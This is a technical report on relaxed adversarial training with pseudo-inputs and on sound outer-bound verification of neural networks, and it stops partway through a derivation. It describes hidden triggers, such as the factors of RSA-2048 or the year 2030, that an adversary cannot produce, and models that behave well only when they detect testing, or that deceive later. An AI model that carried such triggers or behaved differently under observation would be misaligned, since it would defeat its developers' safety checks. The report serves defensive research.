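# Soundness and cost of training AI systems against pseudo-inputs

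## Pseudo-inputs and the problem they were meant to solve

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed method for training an AI system never to behave catastrophically, even in situations its developers cannot reproduce beforehand. It modifies adversarial training, an established technique in which an adversary (a person, a program or another model) looks for inputs that make the system misbehave, and the developers then train the system to behave well on them. In the relaxed version, the adversary may instead supply a pseudo-input, which is a stand-in for an input, such as a description of a situation, and need not correspond to anything the deployed system could receive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in the late 2010s, and Evan Hubinger formalized it in 2019.

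### Catastrophic behaviour and poor performance

Machine learning developers ordinarily score a model on many examples and adjust it to raise the average score. This works well where mistakes do little harm and each one can help correct the next version. But an average hides rare events, and for some systems those matter most. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when users query a language model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a hundred million queries. A test of ten thousand queries has about one chance in ten thousand of catching the misbehaviour, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about ten failures daily.

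Pseudo-inputs were meant to address catastrophic behaviour by AI systems, rather than routine errors such as a few wrong answers a day. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment), defines behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that one day proposes a design for a doomsday device.

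Christiano and Hubinger write "unacceptable" where this report writes "catastrophic". Christiano set two requirements for the definition, which Hubinger (2019) quotes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. First, developers should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, so the definition must cover all intolerable behavior. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard task much harder, so the definition must not be so broad that only a perfect model could comply. An honest mistake therefore counts as acceptable. So does doing nothing of interest, so a model in a baffling situation usually has an easy way to behave acceptably.

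In 2018 Christiano drew a related distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it as they would a flaw in ordinary software. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and he was optimistic about the narrower target of eliminating malign ones. The two are not always separate, because a benign failure can lead to something close to a malign one. For example, if a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction, a slight error in the prediction may lead it to a strategy that works strongly against the person.

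### Adversarial training

The simplest remedy would be to add a penalty for catastrophic behaviour to the loss that training minimises. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this but doubts that it is enough. The guarantee it gives holds on average over the training data and no longer applies once deployment differs from training. A trained model may also pursue an objective other than the one its loss expresses, a problem known as inner alignment. In the worst case, the model behaves well because it is in training.

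In adversarial training, developers search for a system's failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an ideal version and a practical one. Both rely on an oracle that reads a transcript of what the system observed and did, and judges whether it was catastrophic. (Later sections call any procedure that does this a "catastrophe check".) In the ideal version, before each real episode, the developers run the system in every possible environment. Whenever a catastrophic transcript appears, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argued that for a competent learner this process must end, because the number of corrections cannot exceed the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The ideal version is impractical because the search through every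 possible environment grows exponentially.

The practical version replaces that search with a game. An adversary plays the environment, the system plays itself, and the adversary wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Each win is added to the system's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with +1, so that both improve. The system proceeds to a real episode only after the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row. Christiano hoped that if a good enough adversary could not produce a catastrophe, none would occur in a real episode either. He immediately added that the approach had serious problems and would not work on its own.

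Adversarial training has nonetheless become the standard solution for improving a model's worst-case behaviour, according to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025). Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), most of them at Redwood Research, tested it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. As a deliberately modest stand-in for catastrophe, they used story continuations in which someone comes to harm. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier had to detect the harmful ones. The team searched for harmful continuations that the classifier missed, trained it on them, and repeated the process.

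The Alignment Research Center says three kinds of failure can survive adversarial training. Ordinary users may enter inputs that the adversary never considered. Hostile users may search for failures with more resources than the developers had. And a capable system may avoid catastrophic behaviour whenever it detects signs of a test. More effort by the adversary helps with the first two, up to a point, but may not help with the third at all, as Christiano showed with an example he called silly.

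### A trigger that is easy to recognise and hard to produce

RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes and has 617 decimal digits. It was part of a public contest called the RSA Factoring Challenge. When Hubinger wrote in 2019, nobody had published its factors, but he thought someone probably would eventually.

A model could scan each input for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. It would behave catastrophically if it found them and do its job well otherwise.

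The rule takes very little computation, since a computer can multiply two 300-digit numbers in a tiny fraction of a second. Recovering the two numbers from their product is much harder. For example, one multiplication confirms that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but someone who has only 3,233 must try one divisor after another to find 53 and 61. This is merely tedious with four digits, but everyone who had tried to factor the 617-digit number had failed by the time Hubinger wrote.

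Even an adversary that can read the model's code and fully understands the rule would have to factor RSA-2048 to write down an input that causes a catastrophe. Guessing is hopeless because, if each factor is 1,024 bits long, a random number of that length is one of the two with a probability of 2^−1022, or about 2 in 10^308. Every round of the game therefore ends without a catastrophe, the penalty stays at zero, and training leaves the rule unchanged. The model does exactly what a safe model would do on any input that anyone can construct, but it fails once somebody publishes the factors and a user pastes them into a prompt.

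Nobody expects a network to learn this particular rule. The example matters because a model only has to recognise its trigger, whereas the adversary has to produce it, which is far harder for many conditions. Hubinger lists other examples. A model trained on web text might misbehave only when the year is 2030. An adversary can easily type the date, but it cannot supply the detail about the world that a real input from 2030 would contain. Or the trigger might be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics. The adversary cannot even show that this triggering input exists, whereas it can for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime.

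### Describing an input without producing it

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. For example, the adversary can specify "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048" without finding the factors. The developers then assess how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and penalise the model if it would behave catastrophically. This replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set of cases, which is the relaxation that gives relaxed adversarial training its name.

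Hubinger's formal version treats a pseudo-input as a predicate α, a condition that any given input x either meets or fails to meet. Write M for the model, Adv(M) for the pseudo-input that the adversary chooses against it, and C(M, α) for the verdict of the catastrophe check, which is 1 if M behaves catastrophically on α and 0 if it does not. The penalty is then

C(M, Adv(M)).

For the factoring rule, α(x) is true when x contains the two factors. The adversary proposes this α, the check returns 1, and the model receives a penalty that ordinary adversarial training did not give it. In Hubinger's scheme, one overseer both chooses the pseudo-input and checks the model on it. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, for instance a person who can consult the model while thinking. It first looks for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether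 M is in fact unacceptable on it.

The second question is now the hard one. In ordinary adversarial training, developers can check the model's behaviour by running it and looking at the output. With a pseudo-input, there is no concrete input to run the model on, so the overseer must predict the model's behaviour from what it can learn about how the model works. This is easy for a rule written in plain code. But a neural network could carry out the same rule in a scrambled form, and checking whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a lot of computation. Hubinger therefore writes that the approach has little chance of working without transparency, meaning methods that let an overseer understand what goes on inside a network.

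There remains the matter of which descriptions to allow. Christiano put two conditions on the pseudo-input set, that is, on the collection of all pseudo-inputs for which the model can incur a penalty:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid catastrophic behaviour on every pseudo-input in the set.
- If there is any pseudo-input in the set on which the model behaves catastrophically, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

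He wanted to admit descriptions such as "an input that contains X". The adversary can write this in a line, and a model can pass by having no rule that turns X into a catastrophe. He wanted to exclude descriptions such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", which picks out inputs by the model's response to them and so already includes the failure. For example, a check that accepts the pseudo-input "an input on which M behaves catastrophically" at face value must return 1 for every model, safe or dangerous. The penalty is then the same for all models, so it provides no training signal.

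A commenter had found the same difficulty in *Learning with catastrophes*, which assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does. The commenter observed that if the oracle judges only outcomes, no policy is safe, because for any outcome the oracle condemns, some environment displays that outcome regardless of what the system does. The oracle therefore has to judge the decision. Christiano's definition partly did this, since it counted a transcript as catastrophic only if the system had made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that it could fairly be expected to handle them. Pseudo-inputs complicate the plausibility requirement, because a description can be clear even if it fits nothing that will ever happen.

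The two conditions on the pseudo-input set conflict. If the set contains only concrete inputs, the model's task is no harder than before, but the adversary must again factor RSA-2048. If it contains every description that language allows, the adversary can always win with a single sentence, so the model can never pass. The proposal needs a set between these extremes, and Christiano's two examples show that the extremes differ but not where between them the set should lie.

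### The proposal from 2016 to 2022

In a 2018 essay, two years after his account of adversarial training, Christiano listed ways to make the adversary's task easier, including tools for interpreting the network, inputs that are easier to fake, and direct control over part of the model's internal computation. He warned that an adversary with too much control could trivially cause a failure. He also compared the problem with formal verification, the search for a proof that a system never misbehaves. He argued that a proof method in effect enlarges the set of attacks it allows, which can make it much easier to show that no attack succeeds. He suggested extending the catastrophe check to the enlarged set in the same way. A revised version of the essay, *Worst-case guarantees*, followed in 2019.

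Hubinger's post of the same year grew out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. Hubinger found the boundary between admissible and inadmissible descriptions awkward to enforce, and replaced the simple penalty above with one that weights each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up in deployment. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, used a different kind of pseudo-input. His adversary alters the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, so against the factoring rule it only needs to find the switch and flip it. The Alignment Research Center has since presented its methods for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes as further instances of the relaxation the proposal calls for.

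### Two questions

All these versions penalise a model for its behaviour on a set that differs from the set of real inputs, meaning those the model could receive once deployed.

One question is whether the method is sound, meaning that a model that passes the check on the whole pseudo-input set never behaves catastrophically on a real input. A large set does not guarantee this. It might contain a description for the factors of every number ever used in cryptography and still let through a model that starts behaving catastrophically in 2030.

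The other is the capability cost, which is the best performance attainable without the constraint minus the best attainable by models that are safe on the whole pseudo-input set. Christiano's notion of acceptability implies that this difference will be small when the constraint covers only real inputs, but it implies nothing about a larger set. Suppose that the Riemann hypothesis is false. Then no input contains a valid proof of it, and a model that would misbehave only on seeing one is safe in every situation that can arise, yet training still penalizes it. Removing this behavior would not in itself reduce the model's performance. The capability cost arises when the part of the network that triggers the penalty is also useful on real inputs.

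## How outer bounds work in neural network verification

Researchers who verify neural networks have worked out the exact mathematics of the enlargement that Christiano saw in formal proof methods. Their pseudo-inputs are combinations of internal activations, and the set of these pseudo-inputs is an outer bound, which means it contains every combination the network can reach and usually many that it cannot.

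A verification problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property that the output must have for every one of those inputs. In the most studied case, the network classifies images, the permitted inputs are all images that differ from a given one by at most ε in each pixel, and the property is that the correct class keeps the highest score.

Most of these networks use the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network's output is a linear function of its input, but n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network with 300 neurons, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight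 Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

An outer bound avoids this search. Write R for the set of states that the network reaches from the permitted inputs, S for an outer bound, and f for a quantity that must stay low. Because S contains R,

max of f over R ≤ max of f over S.

If the right-hand side is below the danger threshold, the left-hand side is too, and the network is safe on every permitted input. If the right-hand side is above the threshold, the calculation is inconclusive, because the worst state in S may be one that no input produces.

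### Interval propagation

The simplest outer bound gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value and ignores how the values of different neurons go together. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the calculation. Each layer starts from ranges with midpoints μ and radii r. Multiplying by the weights W and adding the biases b gives new ranges with

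μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its output runs from the ReLU of the lowest input to the ReLU of the highest. Repeating these two steps up to the last layer gives a range for the output, at about the cost of running the network twice.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1. It computes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), and outputs y = h1 + h2, which equals |x|. Suppose that any y above 1.5 is catastrophic. The network is safe, because |x| never exceeds 1 on this range.

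Interval propagation starts with x and −x, which both range from −1 to 1. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 1, so their sum, y, ranges from 0 to 2. Since 2 is above 1.5, the check rejects the network.

The value 2 comes from the state h1 = h2 = 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. At least one of the two neurons is always 0, so the reachable pairs (h1, h2) form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Interval propagation replaces the L with a full square, and the check fails at the corner (1, 1), which no input can reach.

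### The triangle relaxation

A tighter outer bound keeps the link between each neuron's output and its input. Suppose that the input a of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of its output z is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The triangle relaxation allows every point in the triangle with these three corners:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

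The first two inequalities bound the output from below by the bent line, and the third bounds it from above by the straight line that joins the bent line's ends. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU does not bend within the range and needs no relaxation. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used such a linear approximation to speed up an exact solver.

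In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons. The upper edges of the triangles are

h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum, so this check accepts the network. The x cancels because both inequalities refer to the same x, a fact that was lost in the intervals.

The triangle relaxation still includes unreachable states. At x = 0 it allows h1 = h2 = ½ and hence y = 1, although the network outputs 0. In the plane of h1 and h2, it fills in the L to make a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No point in that triangle has h1 + h2 above 1, so the unreachable states don't change the verdict here. Both methods are sound, but they include different unreachable states, so one rejects a safe network that the other accepts.

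### Weak duality

Replacing every ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the worst state in the outer bound into a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Good solvers exist for linear programs, but this one has a variable for every activation in the network, and a classifier needs a separate program for each image and each wrong class. Wong and Kolter (2017) considered this impractical, and in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* they found a way to avoid solving the program.

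Their method relies on weak duality. We can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative weight and add the results. If the sum implies that y is at most some number, that number is a valid upper bound, whichever weights we chose. Weights that produce such a bound are a feasible solution to the dual problem, which is to find the weights that give the lowest bound.

Poorly chosen weights make the check more conservative, but they don't make it unsound. In the example, a weight of 1 on each upper edge gives the limit 1. If the first edge has a weight of 1.2 instead, then h1 ≤ 1.2h1 ≤ 0.6x + 0.6, because h1 is not negative. Adding the second edge gives y ≤ 1.1 + 0.1x, which is at most 1.2. This limit is higher than necessary, but it is true and still proves that the network is safe. A weight of 2 gives y ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x, which is at most 2. This limit is also true, but it is too high to prove anything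 about a threshold of 1.5.

The weights therefore serve as a certificate, because anyone can use them to add up the inequalities and confirm the limit without trusting the program that chose them. A verifier can also stop before it has found the best weights. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that returns a valid limit whenever the user interrupts it.

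### From an upper limit to a training loss

Wong and Kolter used the limit to train networks as well as to check them. They call the set of final-layer scores that the permitted inputs can produce the "adversarial polytope", and enclose it in a larger convex set built from the triangles. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) For each wrong class, they compute a lower limit on the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. This is the earlier problem with the signs reversed.

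A single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network computes the dual solution. The pass starts at the output and works back through the weights, much like the gradient computation in ordinary training. It multiplies by 0 at a neuron that is off for all permitted inputs, by 1 at a neuron that is always on, and, with Wong and Kolter's fixed choice of weights, by u/(u − l) at a neuron that could be either. In the |x| network this factor is ½ for both neurons, so the pass brings back ½ to x through h1 and −½ through h2, and these cancel. Both neurons also contribute a constant −lu/(u − l) = ½, so the limit on y is again 1.

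Wong and Kolter compute the ranges [l, u] by the same method, one layer at a time. They note that if the ranges are too loose, an adversary has too much freedom to craft later activations that "don't correspond to any actual input".

Wong and Kolter train the network by putting the worst-case margins into an ordinary loss function in place of the actual ones. The result may be higher than the highest loss on any permitted input, but never lower, and gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. Ordinary adversarial training can underestimate that highest loss, because it penalises the network only for the worst failure the adversary found.

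Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which alters an image in small steps that raise the loss. The attack produced an error rate of 81.68% on a conventionally trained network, and the proof method could guarantee nothing about that network. After training on the upper limit, the error rate under attack was 4.11%, and the method proved that no attack within the permitted changes could push it above 5.82%. The true worst-case error rate lies between those two figures. Training took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as usual. The guarantee also covers only small changes to each pixel. Wong and Kolter point out that other researchers have fooled image classifiers with specially made glasses and with simple rotations, which fall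 outside it.

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the much looser interval bound. For each image, they compute a range for every class's score and assemble the worst case, with the correct class at its lowest score and every other class at its highest. The loss is

L = κ · loss(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The weight κ falls gradually from 1, to ½ in most of the team's experiments, while the permitted change ε grows from 0 to its target. The team found training unstable without a gradual schedule. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

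Gowal and colleagues found that after training with these loose interval bounds, the bounds did almost as well as a solver that aims for exact answers and needs far more computation. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, intervals proved an error rate of at most 2.92%, and the solver proved at most 2.23%. With changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where intervals proved 55.88% and the solver 49.98% for the smallest changes tested. Training had penalised the networks for unreachable states, which changed their internal workings so that the interval bounds fitted them well.

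The |x| network shows how this can happen without any change in behaviour. If we add one neuron and output y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − y) instead of y, the network computes the same function, because y is at most 1 on every permitted input. But interval propagation now bounds 1 − y between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does y′, and the network passes the check. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use a clipping step of this kind in a proof in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, but call it impractical because building it requires already knowing the exact maximum. Networks trained in practice do lose accuracy, and tighter relaxations do not always produce better networks, as a later section reports.

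### Soundness and completeness

Interval propagation and the triangle relaxation are both sound but incomplete. A complete method gives exact limits in every case, so it never rejects a safe network. An incomplete method rejects some safe networks, and its conservativeness is the extent to which it does so. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, a 2026 verification paper, uses the standard description "sound but incomplete" for methods that replace each activation function with linear inequalities.

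Splitting the problem into cases can make a bounding method complete. In the |x| network, if x is between 0 and 1, then h2 is 0 and y equals x. If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and y equals −x. Even interval propagation gives a maximum of 1 in each case, so the check that rejected the whole network accepts both halves. Branch-and-bound does this repeatedly. It computes a limit, splits the problem at a neuron if the limit is too high, and continues with each part. Given enough time, it settles every question about a ReLU network. But every split can double the number of parts, so a complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves some questions unanswered.

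The field's annual contest penalises unsoundness far more than incompleteness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so one false proof cancelled fifteen correct ones. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that reported a failure to supply an input that caused it, since anyone can check such an input by running the network. A proof that is correct for real numbers can still fail on a computer, because computers round them, so the developers of PyRAT, the third-placed tool, designed it to remain sound under rounding.

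### The limit of layer-wise relaxations

Salman and colleagues showed that most of the sound but incomplete verifiers that existed by 2019 belong to one family. Each method in the family encloses the graph of each nonlinear layer separately in a convex set. For a single ReLU, the smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle, so no method in the family can use a tighter set to close the gap to the exact answer. The team also proved that methods based on the dual problem have the same limit, even when they start from the original problem instead of the relaxed one.

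They then measured how much this limit matters. They solved the tightest version of the relaxation exactly, with a linear program for every neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and had undergone ordinary adversarial training on MNIST. The team computed several limits on its worst-case error rate for pixel changes of up to 0.1:

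| Method | What it showed about the worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| Attack by projected gradient descent | At least 15.86% |
| Exact solver with a one-hour time limit | At most 34.37% |
| Tightest layer-wise relaxation | At most 61.59% |
| Wong and Kolter's fast method | At most 71.34% |

The exact solver thus proved the network safe on at least 27% of test images for which the tightest relaxation could not. The relaxation failed on these images only because its bounds were too loose, and no choice of dual weights would have tightened them enough.

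The result was different for a network of the same design trained with Wong and Kolter's loss. Its exact worst-case error rate was 14.45%, and the tightest relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%. Salman and colleagues therefore did not think the barrier ruled out certified training, which can produce networks for which the relaxation gives close bounds. The barrier is a more serious problem for someone verifying a network that others trained for other purposes.

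The team also used an attack to search for the smallest change that would make each network fail. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest harmful change it found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxations could certify as harmless. This comparison used only ten images per dataset, and some of the gap may exist because the attack does not always find the smallest harmful change. The error rates in the table are stronger evidence because an exact solver confirmed that the relaxation had rejected safe cases.

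Mao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. A network can compute the larger of two numbers x1 and x2 as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows the neuron to output ½ when its input is 0. At x1 = x2 = 1, this allows a total of 1.5. The triangle relates the neuron's output only to its input, so it doesn't account for x2 already being at its maximum.

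### What newer verifiers have changed

Adding an inequality that includes x2 gives the correct limit in this example. Since x1 is at most 1, the neuron's output is at most 1 − x2 for every permitted input, so the output plus x2 is at most 1. Several newer verifiers add inequalities that the layer-wise triangle leaves out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation for single neurons and reported a fast algorithm that outperformed the best possible method in Salman and colleagues' family. Other verifiers bound groups of neurons jointly, which is more precise but takes much longer. As a compromise, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds for only a small selection of neurons.

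Mao and colleagues proved that no convex relaxation of this kind can be complete, however much computation it uses within a layer. In the |x| network, for example, the reachable pairs (h1, h2) form an L, and any convex set that contains the L also contains (½, ½). Suppose that later layers multiply the smaller of h1 and h2 by 100. The real output is always 0, because one of the two neurons is always off. But a relaxation that handles the layers one at a time must allow (½, ½), so it gives an upper limit of at least 50. Replacing 100 with a larger number increases the error, without limit. The proof extends to relaxations that treat several layers together, if they cover only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues have checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Every such relaxation therefore fails badly on some network, but it may still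 work well on many others.

Leading verifiers therefore use relaxations inside branch-and-bound. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, which it improves by gradient ascent. It also adds inequalities that exclude unreachable states, and splits the problem where the bounds remain too loose. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes an addition to the tool that discards parts of the input range that are already verified or irrelevant to a given case. The developers say that this more than halves the running time on some control engineering problems. NNV, another tool in the competition, first tests sample inputs for failures. If it finds none, it applies a coarse outer bound, then a finer one and finally, where possible, an exact analysis.

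With these tools, a rejection by a fast relaxation need not be final, because further computation can often show whether the offending state is reachable. But the number of cases can grow exponentially. The 2025 competition allowed at most six hours for each set of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists scalability and speed as the criteria for comparing methods.

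## What a pseudo-input set must satisfy to be sound

People who verify image classifiers have an exact definition of the permitted inputs and can tell whether the network has failed by comparing two scores. Developers who use relaxed adversarial training usually have neither such a definition nor such a test, so they need extra premises to conclude that a model that passed the check is safe.

### The argument

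Write X for the set of real inputs, P for the pseudo-input set and M for the model. Suppose that the catastrophe check gives each pseudo-input α a score C(M, α) and flags α if the score reaches a threshold t. (A check that only answers yes or no gives scores of 1 and 0, with t = 1.) The argument has four premises:

1. Coverage: every real input x has a representative r(x) in P.
2. Dominance: if M behaves catastrophically on x, the check flags r(x), so C(M, r(x)) ≥ t.
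3. Bound: there is a number U below t such that C(M, α) ≤ U for every α in P.
4. Identity: the deployed model is M.

Suppose the deployed model behaves catastrophically on some real input x. By identity, M does too. By coverage, x has a representative in P, and by dominance that representative scores at least t. But the bound rules out any score above U, and U is less than t. This is a contradiction, so no such x exists.

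When verifying ReLU networks, an input's representative is the combination of activations it produces. Coverage holds because the outer bound contains every reachable combination. Dominance holds because the activations determine the output, so an input and its representative have the same score. Weak duality gives the bound on the score.

Members of P that represent no real input make the check more conservative but not unsound, as with an outer bound. If a premise fails, the model may still be safe, but passing the check no longer proves that it is.

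### A counterexample to each premise

Suppose a controller reads the pressure in a tank as a whole number from 0 to 99 and decides whether to open a valve. Opening the valve at 80 or above is catastrophic. The pseudo-inputs are ten descriptions, from "a pressure from 0 to 9" up to "a pressure from 90 to 99". The check returns 1 for a description if the controller would open the valve at at least one dangerous pressure that fits it, and 0 otherwise. Ten correct verdicts of 0 prove that the controller is safe at all hundred pressures.

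Coverage fails if an engineer later installs a sensor that reads up to 109. A controller that opens the valve only at 105 passes all ten checks, because none of the descriptions includes 105.

Dominance fails if the check wrongly predicts what the controller will do. Suppose the check runs the controller on just one pressure from each range. If it tests 85 and the controller opens the valve only at 87, the description "a pressure from 80 to 89" gets a 0. Dominance also fails if the check predicts the behaviour correctly but evaluates it incorrectly. If the person who wrote the check mistakenly thought the valve was safe to open at any pressure below 90, a controller that opens it at 85 would pass.

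The bound fails if an adversary examines only nine of the ten descriptions, finds nothing and reports a maximum of 0. That 0 is the highest score among those nine, and the next section explains why such a search cannot establish an upper limit.

Identity fails if the developers alter the controller after checking it. Suppose it opens the valve at any pressure up to 79.6, which includes 79 but not 80. The developers then round its parameters to whole numbers to fit it onto a cheaper chip. The limit becomes 80, so the controller now opens the valve at 80.

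Identity is harder to ensure for a system that changes while in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that has learned to train policies of its own. A strong guarantee that the model isn't deceiving its developers may not apply to the policies it produces. Another model might behave well only because it hasn't yet worked out that deception would serve its goal, and it could work this out with more time to think. Developers can restore identity by treating whatever the model has learned or concluded since the check as part of its input. Coverage then has to extend to every state the model could reach through such learning or reasoning.

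### Three readings of "the model fails on this description"

A description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" fits many inputs, and a model may behave well on some of them and catastrophically on others. In Hubinger's formal version of the proposal, the overseer judges whether model M is "unacceptable on pseudo-input α". "Unacceptable" could mean that M behaves catastrophically on at least one real input that fits α, on all such inputs, or with at least a certain probability.

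To see the difference, change the factoring rule so that the model misbehaves only if the input contains the factors and bears the date 1 January. Assume that such inputs are equally likely to arrive on each of 365 days. The verdicts on the description "contains the factors of RSA-2048" are then:

| Model | Fails on some input | Fails on every input | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves whenever it sees the factors | Yes | Yes | 100% |
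| Misbehaves if it sees the factors on 1 January | Yes | No | 0.27% |
| Ignores the factors | No | No | 0% |

The some-input reading preserves soundness. If M behaves catastrophically on x, and x fits its representative, then M behaves catastrophically on at least one input that fits the representative. Dominance therefore follows from the definition.

The every-input reading doesn't preserve soundness. An input that contains the factors and is dated 2 January fits the description, and the model handles it well, so the check returns 0. Training therefore leaves the rule in place, and the model can fail on every New Year's Day once somebody publishes the factors.

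Under the probability reading, the result depends on the threshold. The New Year's Day model is accepted at 1% but rejected at 0.1%. If users paste the factors into a thousand messages spread evenly over the year, the accepted model will fail on two or three of them. To be sure of catching every failure, developers would have to set the threshold no higher than the probability of the least likely input that fits the description. If the trigger also includes a password of twenty random letters, that probability could be as low as 1 in 2 × 10^28, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely. Hubinger's later version of the penalty nevertheless uses this reading, for reasons explained later in this report.

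The readings also differ when no input fits the description. Suppose again that the Riemann hypothesis is false, so that no input contains a valid proof of it. Every model then fails on "an input that contains a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis" under the every-input reading, because no input can serve as a counterexample, and passes under the some-input reading. But the overseer doesn't know whether the hypothesis is false, so to stay sound it must flag any model that would misbehave if it saw such a proof, even though one may not exist.

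Under the some-input reading, broader descriptions make the overseer's work harder. If P contains only the description "an input", every real input fits it, so coverage is immediate. But to give the right verdict, the overseer must determine whether M fails on any input, which is the original problem. At the other extreme, if every pseudo-input is a concrete input, the overseer can run M on each one, but coverage requires a complete list of inputs. Hubinger makes a similar point about the description "an input such that M is unacceptable". The work "still has to happen somewhere", and if the adversary may propose this description, all of it falls to the overseer when assessing M.

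### More attacks and smaller certificates

Christiano's 2018 comparison with formal verification is based on duality. The dual of the adversary's search for a failure is a certificate that lists every input and shows that the system behaves well on each. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, this certificate would have 2^784 entries, or about 10^236. A proof system makes the certificate smaller by enlarging the set of attacks that the proof must rule out.

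One of Christiano's examples is first-order logic, in which much of mathematics can be written. A statement has a proof from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. The adversary can therefore block a proof of safety by finding any such structure that contains an attack, even one that the axioms were not meant to describe.

Suppose a program behaves catastrophically only if its input contains a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists and the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Some structure therefore satisfies the axioms and contains an object that meets the definition of such a proof within that structure. That object is a pseudo-input, and because of it, no one can prove the program safe from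 those axioms alone. Christiano notes that adding pseudo-inputs to the real inputs matters only when there are infinitely many inputs. With finitely many, a proof can check each one.

Another of his examples is the sum-of-squares proof, which relies on the fact that a square is never negative. Take three switches, x1, x2 and x3, each set to 1 or −1. Let f be the number of pairs that disagree, and suppose that f = 3 would be catastrophic. This can't happen, because with only two positions, at least two of the switches must agree, so f is at most 2. A complete list would prove this by going through all eight settings. A sum-of-squares proof starts from a single line:

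0 ≤ (x1 + x2 + x3)² = 3 + 2s, where s = x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3.

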